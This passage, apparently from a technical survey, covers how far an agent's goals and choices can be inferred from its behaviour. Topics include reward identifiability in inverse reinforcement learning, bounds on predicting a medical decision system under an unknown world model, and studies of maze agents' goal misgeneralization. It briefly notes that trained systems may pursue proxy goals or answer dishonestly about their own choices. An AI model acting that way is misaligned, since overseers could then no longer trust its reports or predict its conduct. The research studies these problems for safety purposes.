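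Changing the discount factor can cause a similar problem when the recovered reward differs from the original by potential shaping. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination for a reward of 4, or go through a middle state for 0 on the first step and 5 on the second. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 4.5, so the agent takes it. Shaping with Φ = 100 at the middle state and 0 elsewhere adds 90 to the first step and subtracts 100 from the second, so the detour is still worth 90 + 0.9 × (5 − 100) = 4.5. If γ rises to 0.99 and both reward functions stay fixed, the detour is worth 4.95 under the original reward but −4.05 under the shaped one, so an agent maximizing the original still takes the detour while one maximizing the shaped reward goes straight.

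Lemma 114 applies only if the reward can vary with the state an action leads to. Skalse and colleagues point out that redistribution can't change rewards that depend only on the current state and action. In the example, action a would then be worth 0.5 wherever it led. Restricting rewards in this way settles the forecast by assuming that the agent doesn't care whether it reaches s1 or s2, which is what the observer wanted to find out.

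### Separating the reward from the agent's mistakes

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. This is a strong assumption about people, who forget things, plan badly and change their minds. Many people also discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for the benefits one step after that. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 beforehand, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate show that observing agents with non-exponential discounting generally does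 not provide enough information to identify even the correct optimal policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing an agent's behaviour is not enough to infer both its reward and how it plans. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward and the planner p is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

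Every reward is compatible with π when paired with some planner, because a planner can ignore its input and return π. A robot that always fetches the red cup may want the cup and plan well, may want to avoid it and always choose the worst available action, or may want nothing and follow a fixed table of responses.

Most people would reject the last two accounts as contrived and choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. Applying a planner to a reward is a short operation, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. They then construct three pairs from the policy with very little extra code:

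- a planner that returns π for every reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward negated.

These degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity. A realistic account of a person's values and biases contains information that the policy alone does not, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex. Even if a preference for simplicity ruled out the degenerate pairs, it would not determine the reward's sign, because negating both the planner and the reward in any pair (p, R) gives the same policy at about the same complexity.

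The argument is partly informal. Complexity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could contrive a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Their claim is limited to reasonable languages, where operations like adding a minus sign take little code. They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about the reward or the planner, and that these cannot come from observation. People seem to share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

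This problem is more serious for someone who wants to help an agent than for someone who only wants to predict it. A helper that mistakes R for −R does harm. A forecaster gets the same prediction from both pairs in any environment, as long as each reward stays with its own planner, because the two minus signs cancel. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls such sets of preferences "prediction-identical". The forecast goes wrong if the forecaster combines the reward from one pair with the planner from another. This can happen in inverse reinforcement learning whenever the method assumes a noisily rational planner for an agent that plans in some other way.

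The fixed-table account also fits everything the robot has done, but it gives no forecast for situations missing from the table. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows the whole policy. A forecaster who has seen only the training situations has to choose an account that extends beyond them, and simplicity alone doesn't justify the choice.

### Observing the agent in several environments

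If several rewards fit an agent's behavior in one environment, its behavior in a second may rule some of them out. In the example with s1 and s2, suppose an observer watches a Boltzmann-rational agent when the probability of s1 is 0.5 and again when it is 0.9, and the agent adapts to the change. If the observer infers from the agent's choices that a is worth 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, the reward must be 1 for s1 and 0 for s2. The observer can then predict the agent's choice at any other probability of s1.

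Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version for maximal-causal-entropy agents. An agent's policies in two environments with the same reward and suitably different dynamics or discounts determine the reward up to an added constant, if any reward fits both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test of whether two environments differ enough. With |S| states, there are 2|S| unknown state values, one for each state in each environment. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of equations linking these values has rank 2|S| − 1. No pair of environments can determine the constant, because adding the same amount to every reward never changes which actions are best.

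Two environments are enough in these theorems because the reward depends only on the state and action. If it also depends on the next state, each new environment adds only one equation for the rewards of an action's possible outcomes, so an action with ten possible outcomes could need ten suitably different environments.

The observer must also know the dynamics and discount factor in each environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examined a toy problem with two expert policies whose discount factors were unknown. For every pair of discount factors on a fine grid, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced the experts' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks, yet an observer who had assumed the discount factors for one of them would have seen it as the unique answer.

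Observing a policy in more environments does not necessarily resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identify between planner and reward, because negating both leaves the behaviour unchanged in every environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch avoid this ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance.

### Choosing for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a way to avoid relying on an arbitrary candidate reward when no further data can determine which one is correct. They consider every reward compatible with the data and choose the answer whose largest possible error is smallest.

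They illustrate this with a simulated road on which an agent called Alice can meet a ball, a square or a triangle. Her true rewards for these are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, but the algorithm doesn't know them and has to estimate how much more she values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback (demonstrations and comparisons), the differences under compatible rewards range from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary compatible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

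The estimate is still very uncertain. Its range includes negative numbers, so the feedback does not establish which of the two policies Alice prefers. But the method bounds how far off the estimate could be, which helps in deciding whether to collect more feedback before using it. Similar bounds appear in work on predicting agents whose world models are unknown.

Lazzati and Metelli limit all rewards to between 0 and 1. In the example with s1 and s2, these limits put a's new value between 0.1 and 0.9, so the robust estimate is 0.5, with an error of up to 0.4. That range includes b's value of 0.6, so the estimate isn't precise enough to predict the choice between a and b. Without limits, Lemma 114 allows any value, so no estimate has a finite worst-case error.

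### Querying a trained policy

A trained policy is much easier to study than a person. Its developers can copy it, return it to the same state thousands of times and often read its action probabilities directly, which removes sampling error. They also know the reward, dynamics and discount used in training, so they have less to guess about the environment.

More queries in the training environment do not remove the ambiguity, because the theorems about shaping and redistribution already assume unlimited data. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise assume perfect knowledge of the policy. Knowing the training reward is also not enough to determine what the agent pursues, as the CoinRun experiments showed.

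Queries help when they cover new conditions. Developers can put the policy in an environment where s1 has probability 0.9 and see what it does, without inferring a reward. They can also choose a varied set of environments, fit a reward to some of them and check its predictions in the others. Both methods work only for conditions that developers can think of and simulate.

A trained network also differs from the agents in the identifiability theorems. The theorems assume that the agent's policy is the right one for each environment, so it changes when the dynamics change. A network with fixed parameters gives the same action probabilities whenever its input is the same. If nothing in its input indicates that s1 has become more likely, it will keep choosing b at the same rate, whatever reward its training behaviour seemed to maximise. Retraining it in the new environment would adapt its policy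 to the new dynamics, but might also change the goal the developers were trying to identify. To predict the original network's choice from a reward, an observer therefore also needs to know what the network's behaviour implies about the consequences of each action.

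## A medical decision system and the limits of predicting it from its behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that an observer knows an agent's world model, meaning how the agent expects the world to respond, and tries to infer the agent's reward. Bellot and colleagues instead assume that the observer knows what the agent tries to maximise but not its world model, and ask how much the agent's behaviour in training reveals about its choices elsewhere. Their running example is a system that chooses medical treatments.

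For each patient, the system picks treatment 0 or treatment 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and the system tries to maximise the average of Y. Blood pressure, Z, is also 0 or 1 and affects the outcome. A hidden variable U covers everything else that matters about a patient, such as fitness or attitude to health, and divides patients into five equally common types. The developers are considering using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for all of them. The system has information about the drug, and the observer wants to predict which treatment it will choose.

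### Two world models that fit the same data

Bellot and colleagues describe both the world and the system's picture of it with structural causal models. Such a model contains observed variables, hidden variables with a probability distribution, and an equation for each observed variable that calculates its value from other variables. The equations must not form loops. An intervention, written do(Z = 1), replaces the equation for Z with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The second drug is an intervention of this kind. Bellot and colleagues use the model only to represent how the system decides and make no claim about the system's internal workings.

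The observer can't see the system's world model, so some assumption has to connect it to the data. Bellot and colleagues call a system grounded in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities after every possible decision:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

Here P̂ is the system's belief, P is the actual probability, and V stands for all the observed variables. A grounded medical system's beliefs exactly match how often each treatment succeeds in the training population, and how often success occurs with each level of blood pressure. This is a reasonable assumption after long training with reward, if the system tried both treatments often enough.

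Many world models satisfy it. The table shows two of them, with the outcomes of treatments 0 and 1 under T0 and T1. Each row is a type of patient, except the last, which gives averages.

| Type (U) | Z in training | T0 in training | T1 in training | Model A, Z set to 1: T0 | Model A, Z set to 1: T1 | Model B, Z set to 1: T0 | Model B, Z set to 1: T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
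| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The training columns are the same for both models, so the models match on everything observable. In training, a system with either model prefers treatment 1 because it works for 60% of patients, while treatment 0 works for 40%. Once the drug sets Z to 1, a system with model A still prefers treatment 1, by 0.8 to 0.2, but a system with model B prefers treatment 0, by 0.8 to 0.4.

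The training data don't justify predicting treatment 1, even though among training patients whose blood pressure was already 1, it always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. Those patients are all of types 1 and 4. The drug also sets Z to 1 for types 2, 3 and 5, and the training data don't show how these patients respond at that level. The two models differ only for these patients. The observer can't predict the choice here despite knowing the reward, whereas in the earlier example with states s1 and s2, the observer knew the dynamics and the ambiguity was in the reward.

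### Ruling out a decision

Bellot and colleagues compare two decisions, d and d*, by the system's preference gap, which is the difference between the outcomes it expects from them in the new setting:

Δ(d over d*) = Ê[Y | do(σ, d), c] − Ê[Y | do(σ, d*), c]

Ê is an expectation under the system's world model, σ is the change in the environment, and c is the context, which is what the system observes about a case before deciding. If the gap is positive, the system prefers d to d*. If the smallest gap allowed by any world model compatible with the data is positive, the observer can conclude that the system will not choose d*. A system is weakly predictable when the observer can rule out at least one decision this way, and strongly predictable when the observer can rule out all but one. With two treatments, weak and strong predictability are equivalent.

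Theorem 1 gives the exact condition when the change sets some variables to known values z. The observer can rule out d* if and only if L(d) > H(d*) for some other decision d, where

L(d) = y_d r_d / (r_d + q_d)

H(d*) = (y_d* r_d* + q_d*) / (r_d* + q_d*)

L(d) is the lowest average outcome the system could expect from d, and H(d*) is the highest it could expect from d*. For training cases under decision d, r_d is the share in which the variables already had the values z in context c, y_d is the average outcome in those cases, and q_d is the share in which the variables had other values. Grounding fixes all of these.

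The data do not show how the cases counted in q_d would turn out at z. The formulas for L(d) and H(d*) both assume that all such cases would show context c, but L(d) assumes that they would all turn out badly, and H(d*) assumes that they would all turn out well.

The medical system has no context, so both denominators equal 1. Types 1 and 4, or 40% of patients, already had Z = 1, so r is 0.4 and q is 0.6. Treatment 1 worked for both of these types, so it contributes 0.4 to the average, while treatment 0 worked for only one and contributes 0.2. The other 60% of patients could add anything from 0 to 0.6 to either figure.

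| Treatment | Lowest expected outcome | Highest expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. No analysis of the same data could raise the first bound, because Model B's gap in favour of treatment 1 is exactly −0.4.

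The data narrow the range, since without them both bounds would be −1. Treatment 1's advantage could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Most of that range is positive, but this does not show that the system will probably choose treatment 1, because the theorem assigns no probabilities to world models.

With different numbers, the theorem can give a firm prediction. Suppose that, among training cases with the value z, the average outcome was 0.9 under d and 0.3 under d*. There is no context, and z occurred with probability p under both decisions. The observer can rule out d* when

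0.9p > 0.3p + (1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 0.625. At p = 0.8 the smallest possible gap is 0.28, so the system will not choose d*. At p = 0.5 the smallest gap is −0.2, and d* remains possible even though it did much worse in training.

Even if d had always succeeded at z and d* had always failed, p would have to exceed 0.5. This limits how useful Theorem 1 is for situations that were truly absent from training. The theorem works when a change makes a common condition universal, but if z almost never occurred in training, the smallest gap is close to −1 whatever the system did in the other cases.

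Context makes the condition harder to meet. If p is still 0.8 and the averages are still 0.9 and 0.3, but a quarter of the cases with z also showed context c, then r and q are both 0.2. This gives L(d) = 0.18/0.4 = 0.45 and H(d*) = 0.26/0.4 = 0.65. The observer can no longer rule out d* for patients who show c, because patients whose blood pressure the drug changed might make up half of that group.

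### More and less information about the change

A system may have trained in several environments, including some that already fixed some of the variables that are about to change. Under Theorem 2, the observer can take L(d) from the environment where it is highest and H(d*) from the environment where it is lowest. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding an experimental environment to ordinary training never loosens the bounds.

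Suppose the new setting fixes both blood pressure and diet, and each independently has the required value in 70% of ordinary cases. Both have it in only 49% of cases, which is too few for an observer to rule out any decision. If the system is also grounded in an environment where everyone follows the diet, only blood pressure has to match, which happens in 70% of cases. If the two decisions have average outcomes of 0.9 and 0.3 in those cases, the observer can rule out the worse one.

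Sometimes nobody can describe the change precisely, and a hospital might tell the system only that its patients' blood pressure now has different causes. The system is then not even weakly predictable (Theorem 3), because the gap between any two decisions can be anywhere from −1 to 1, whatever the training data. Bellot and colleagues prove this by constructing world models that reach both extremes.

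In one such model of the medical example, the change reverses every patient's blood pressure, and at the reversed level treatment 1 fails for everyone and treatment 0 succeeds for everyone. No type of patient appeared at its reversed level during training, so this model fits the data perfectly, as does a model with the treatments swapped.

Developers often have some data about the people a system will serve, even if they don't know why those people differ. Theorem 4 covers a system that has learned how common each context is in the new population. Suppose the context is blood pressure alone, which was 1 for 40% of the mostly young training patients and is 1 for 90% of an older population. For patients with Z = 1, the bound becomes

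Δ(d over d*) ≥ 1 − [2 − P(z) − (P_d(z, Y = 1) − P_d*(z, Y = 1))] / P_σ(z)

where P(z) and P_σ(z) are the shares of the training population and the new population with that blood pressure, and P_d(z, Y = 1) is the share of training patients who had it and did well under d. For treatment 1 over treatment 0 this gives 1 − (2 − 0.4 − 0.2)/0.9, or about −0.56. In the other direction it gives −1, so the new data say nothing about whether the system might strongly prefer treatment 1. If P_σ(z) rises to 1, the bounds return to −0.4 and −0.8.

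In the example with averages of 0.9 and 0.3, a new population with P_σ(z) = 0.9 raises the required training share from 0.625 to about 0.69. Knowing the new population can therefore be enough to rule out a decision, which is impossible under Theorem 3. The bound in Theorem 4 is not always the best possible, so a system may be predictable even where the formula gives a negative number.

### When the assumptions hold only roughly

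A real system's beliefs do not match the training probabilities exactly, so Bellot and colleagues also consider approximate grounding, in which the two may differ by a limited amount. They allow a total variation distance of 0.1, which means the system's probability for any event may be off by up to 0.1. They then sample many sets of beliefs within this limit and take the worst. The bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. Random sampling can miss the worst case, and choosing the errors deliberately lowers the bounds further, to −0.6 and −0.9.

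A system may also fail to choose the best option when two options are close. If it reliably rejects a decision only when another is better by more than λ, the smallest gap must exceed λ instead of zero. In the example with averages of 0.9 and 0.3, p must be above about 0.69 when λ = 0.1.

A more serious problem arises if the system pursues something other than the outcome that the observer measures. Let Y* be the system's own idea of a healthy patient, which may differ from the measured outcome Y. Bellot and colleagues assume that whenever Y is 1 in training, Y* is also 1 with probability at least α, for every treatment and level of blood pressure. The bound is then

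Δ(d over d*) ≥ α P_d(z, Y = 1) − 1

With α = 0.9, the bound is −0.64 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −0.82 for the reverse. Bellot and colleagues present this as evidence that behaviour under a proxy goal is predictable within limits. But α and the probability are both at most 1, so the bound can never be positive, and the assumption alone never rules out a decision. The assumption limits how often the system overlooks a healthy patient, but not how often it mistakes an unhealthy patient for a healthy one. The system might therefore rate a treatment that usually fails as excellent.

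An assumption about the second kind of error would help. In the earlier case, p was 0.8 and the averages were 0.9 and 0.3. If we assume that Y* is 1 for at least 90% of patients who do well and at most 10% of those who do badly, the smallest gap is about 0.15, and the observer can rule out the worse decision.

Both versions require the observer to know how the measured outcome is statistically linked to a goal that nobody can observe. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that without this link the gap is unconstrained. They argue that the link need only hold in training, because the bounds already allow for everything that could happen outside training. That is an advantage, but the observer still needs a source for the figure of 0.9.

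The medical system's behaviour in training cannot show what it prefers in situations absent from training, for the same reason that the CoinRun agent's behaviour could not identify its goal. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end of the level agreed perfectly in training, but levels with moved coins had probability zero there, so the bound for those levels is −1.

Knowledge of causal structure can narrow the range much more. If the observer knew that no hidden variable in the system's world model affects both blood pressure and the outcome, they could infer that the system expects patients given the drug to respond like patients whose blood pressure was already 1. The system would then expect 1.0 from treatment 1 and 0.5 from treatment 0, and would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker assumption, that another observed variable accounts for any link between blood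 pressure and the outcome, and show that it gives strictly tighter bounds. Either assumption has to hold in the system's world model, not just in reality, so Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the system about it.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

A world model also implies what would have happened in other circumstances, and some definitions of fairness and harm depend on this. On one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if the expected outcome would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group. By Theorem 5, the gap between these two expected outcomes in the system's world model can be anywhere from −m to 1 − m, where m is the average outcome under the decision for patients in the patient's own group.

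With m = 0.7, for example, the system might believe that belonging to the other group would have changed the average by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. This range always has width 1 and includes zero. An observer can therefore never tell from behaviour alone whether the system regards its decision as unfair or as close to fair.

The harm of a decision, compared with a default, is the share of patients for whom the decision fails and the default would have succeeded. The formula printed as Theorem 6 can't be right, because it gives a harm of 1 when both treatments always succeed. Bellot and colleagues' own definition leads to

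max{0, E_0 − E_d} ≤ harm ≤ min{E_0, 1 − E_d}

where E_0 and E_d are the average outcomes of the default and the decision. Treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of training patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the system might believe that choosing treatment 1 harms nobody or that it harms up to 40% of patients. Models A and B both put the figure at 20%, because type 3 patients do well only on treatment 0.

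### Whether capable systems must have world models

All these results assume that some structural causal model describes the system's behaviour both in training and in the new setting. Bellot and colleagues concede that this assumption requires a degree of consistency that some systems may lack. The assumption also requires the system to take account of the change, which a network with fixed parameters can do only if its input shows that the patient takes the second drug.

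Bellot and colleagues support the assumption by citing theorems that connect capability with world models. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that receives a description of a change in its environment and returns a policy. They prove that if the agent's regret stays low over a large set of such changes, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment. For an optimal agent, this model converges to the true one.

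The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition. To act well after a change, the agent has to know how its utility depends on its direct causes. If those causes change, the agent has to know what affects them, and so on back through everything that influences the utility. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, as most agents' actions do.

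This theorem assumes something close to what the observer wants to find out. An agent with low regret under the second drug would, by definition, choose a treatment that works well there. If the observer already knew that the agent had low regret, the remaining question would be which treatment works, and a medical trial could answer it. The theorem is more useful when the observer has tested the system under many changes and wants to know why it coped with them. It gives no reason to think that a system trained only on ordinary patients has the right causal model.

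In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement that the agent cope with new environments. Their agent stays in one environment but pursues many goals, some of them sequences of sub-goals. One can then infer from its policy how likely an action is to lead from one state to another.

Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.7, and an agent must choose between two goals. The first is to press button a and then succeed at most k times in ten tries. The second is to press button b and then succeed more than k times. An optimal agent presses b when k is 6 or less and a when k is 7 or more. An observer who knows nothing about the environment can therefore estimate the probability as 7/10 from the value of k at which the agent switches.

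The agent need not be optimal. If it achieves every goal of up to n sub-goals with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, the error in the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.05 when n is 201. With δ = 0.5, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires n = 101. Richens and colleagues tested a related procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every length tested, so the bound above gives no useful limit on their error. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

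*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state, as long as δ is below 1/2. At δ = 1/2, an agent could press either button with equal probability and reveal nothing. The extension depends on stating the goals in terms of hidden states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

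These theorems support the medical example less than they might seem to. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any transition probabilities. The medical system makes one decision per patient, so it is more like this kind of agent than one that pursues long sequences of goals.

For agents with longer goals, the theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's dynamics. It doesn't show that the agent uses this information to make decisions. The reconstruction also describes the true dynamics, while the forecast depends on what the system believes. Richens and colleagues can recover the agent's own model by assuming that its behaviour is nearly optimal according to that model, but this presupposes that the agent has a world model.

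Even an exact reconstruction would not settle the choice of treatment. It would show that the system knows how often each decision leads to each result in the familiar environment. Grounding already assumes roughly this, and models A and B are both grounded. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that when two variables change together, the transition probabilities generally do not determine which causes the other. An agent can pursue new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which causes which, but it needs to know this to cope with changes to the environment.

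An observer could also ask the system which treatment it would choose, or what it believes the second drug does. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because a system may not do what it says. Friedl and colleagues showed that training a system on correct feedback does not guarantee honest answers.

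## Maze agents choosing between unfamiliar pairs of objects

Several goals or world models can usually explain a single policy's behaviour in training. Brown and Young use the behaviour of other agents as further evidence. They trained 298 agents in slightly different ways, tested them all in the same unfamiliar situations, and looked for a rule that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Such a rule would let an observer predict what a new agent will choose without first watching it choose.

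### Training on one object and testing on two

Each agent moves through an 8×8 maze, one cell at a time. Every cell has a 20% chance of being a wall, and each training episode takes place in a new maze. The agent receives an image of the maze, which contains a goal object such as a red cross. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 200 steps. Each step that doesn't reach the goal gives a reward of −0.1. The twelve goal objects combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

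Brown and Young trained one agent on each of these goals for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each of the twelve agents for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals, which gave 96 agents with two training stages. The other 190 agents trained in mazes that sometimes held a distractor, a second object with no effect on the reward.

Brown and Young added a colour (green) and two shapes (circle and hollow diamond) that had never been goals, which brought the number of test objects to 24. These objects form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and they recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. An agent trained without distractors had never faced two objects at once, so its reward did not determine which one it should go to.

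Counting the first object reached can misrepresent an agent's preference, because the agent can run into one object on its way to the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in smaller mazes by making one of the objects invisible. Their agent still stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated an 80% share as a full preference. The figure may differ in Brown and Young's mazes, but accidental contacts would make their agents' preferences look weaker than they are.

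### Whether the choices fit one scale

Brown and Young tested whether the choices were consistent with Elo scores, the ratings best known from chess. An Elo model is Boltzmann-rational choice in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of being chosen. They also entered "neither object" as a competitor and fixed its score at zero, so the agent is more likely to reach an object with a positive score than to run out of time.

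For each agent, the 276 pairs were divided into four groups. Scores fitted to three groups were used to predict the choices in the fourth, and each group was held out once. Excluding near-ties, in which the two objects' shares differed by less than ten percentage points, the scores predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted probabilities were off by about nine percentage points on average.

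Passing the test requires more than preferences without cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that Elo scores can rank two competitors in the wrong order even when the results are transitive. Suppose an agent picks A over B in 60% of episodes, A over C in 60%, and B over C in 95%. These preferences contain no cycle, and A is the favourite in both of its pairs. But the agent picks B over C so often that the best-fitting Elo scores give B about a 56% chance of being picked over A. Some of the 10% of pairs that Brown and Young's scores got wrong may be of this kind, so those errors don't show that the agents' preferences are cyclic.

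Every object in a held-out pair also appeared in many of the pairs used for fitting. As with the household robot's cups, the 89.73% figure is therefore evidence for the scores of these objects, but not for predictions about a new object.

### Shape, colour and early goals

To find out which features matter, Brown and Young averaged each agent's scores over all objects that share a feature, such as all the red ones. Among agents with one training stage, preferences for shape usually carried over to new objects more strongly than preferences for colour. The preference for crosses carried over most strongly, and the preference for black, which is also the colour of the walls, carried over least. One exception was an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, whereas an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red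 objects.

An earlier experiment seemed to show the opposite. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the later version of the CoinRun paper, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it generally went to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this test was flawed because the program shrinks each image before passing it to the network. The shrinking made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time, so the agent often could not see the red line. Brown and Young used a convolutional network, a kind that processes images, and attribute their result to the known tendency of such networks to classify by shape. The older agents were convolutional too, so an observer can't predict from the type of network alone which feature an agent will follow.

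Agents trained in two stages kept values from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature earned it any reward in the second stage. Brown and Young checked this across all the two-stage agents without distractors by comparing agents whose training differed only in the feature in question. Features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in agents that never trained on them.

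When an agent trained on one goal and then on another that shared a feature with it, the shared feature gained value and the new feature gained less than usual. For example, after training on a red diamond, training on a red cross mostly strengthened the agent's preference for red. The agent valued crosses far less than one trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the final preferences substantially. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had no features in common.

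The training curves fit this account. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but for some agents it didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

### Simulating how values form

Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method called latent policy gradients. It simulates how training would change ten numbers, the latent variables w, instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters.

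It describes an object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The object's value is

v = φ · Sw

S is the ten-by-ten saliency matrix. Its diagonal entries set how readily each feature gains value in training, and the others let training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. In a maze with objects a and b, whose values are v_a and v_b, the probabilities of reaching a, b and neither are proportional to exp(v_a), exp(v_b) and 1.

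The simulation then trains this small model in place of the real agent. If the maze holds only the goal g, the model reaches it with probability p = σ(v_g). Training adjusts w to increase

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The entropy h(p) is largest when p is one half, so the second term penalises near-certainty, and τ sets how much this counts. Without it, the goal's value would grow without limit. The gradient of J is

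∇J = (1 − τv_g) σ(v_g) (1 − σ(v_g)) Sᵀφ_g

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. Everything before Sᵀφ_g is a single number, so w can only move back or forth along one direction. It comes to rest when v_g reaches 1/τ, the target value.

Many settings of w give the goal its target value. Together they form a hyperplane, the ten-dimensional counterpart of a flat surface, and training moves w to the nearest point on it. In other words, training projects w onto the hyperplane:

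w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ_g · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²] Sᵀφ_g

A second stage starts from this point and projects it again, onto the hyperplane of the new goal. A distractor adds another term to the gradient, which lowers the value of the distractor's features.

A two-feature example shows how this works. Let S be diagonal, with entries 2 for cross and 1 for red, let the target value be 4, and start with both weights at 0. For a red cross, Sᵀφ is (2, 1), whose squared length is 5. The goal's value must rise from 0 to 4, so w becomes 4/5 × (2, 1) = (1.6, 0.8). Multiplying by S again gives values of 3.2 for cross and 0.8 for red, which add up to the target of 4.

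A cross of another colour is then worth 3.2 and a red object of another shape 0.8. If the agent reaches one of the two, it reaches the cross with probability σ(2.4), or about 92%. Training rewarded both features equally, and the difference comes entirely from S. S scales both the changes to the weights and the conversion of weights into values, so a feature with twice the saliency ends up with four times the value.

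Adding a third feature, ring, with a saliency of 2, reproduces the effects of two-stage training.

| Training | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3.2 | 1.44 | 2.56 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 2.56 | 1.44 | 3.2 |

When the second stage of the third row begins, a red ring is already worth 0.8 because it is red. The remaining 3.2 is split between red and ring, so ring ends up with 2.56 instead of 3.2. The value of cross doesn't change because no cross appears in the second stage. If the first goal had been a blue cross, ring would have reached 3.2, and the order of the stages would have made no difference.

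Brown and Young took the idea from the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts a similar effect called blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that is later played with the light, because the light already predicts the food.

### Tendencies that exist before training

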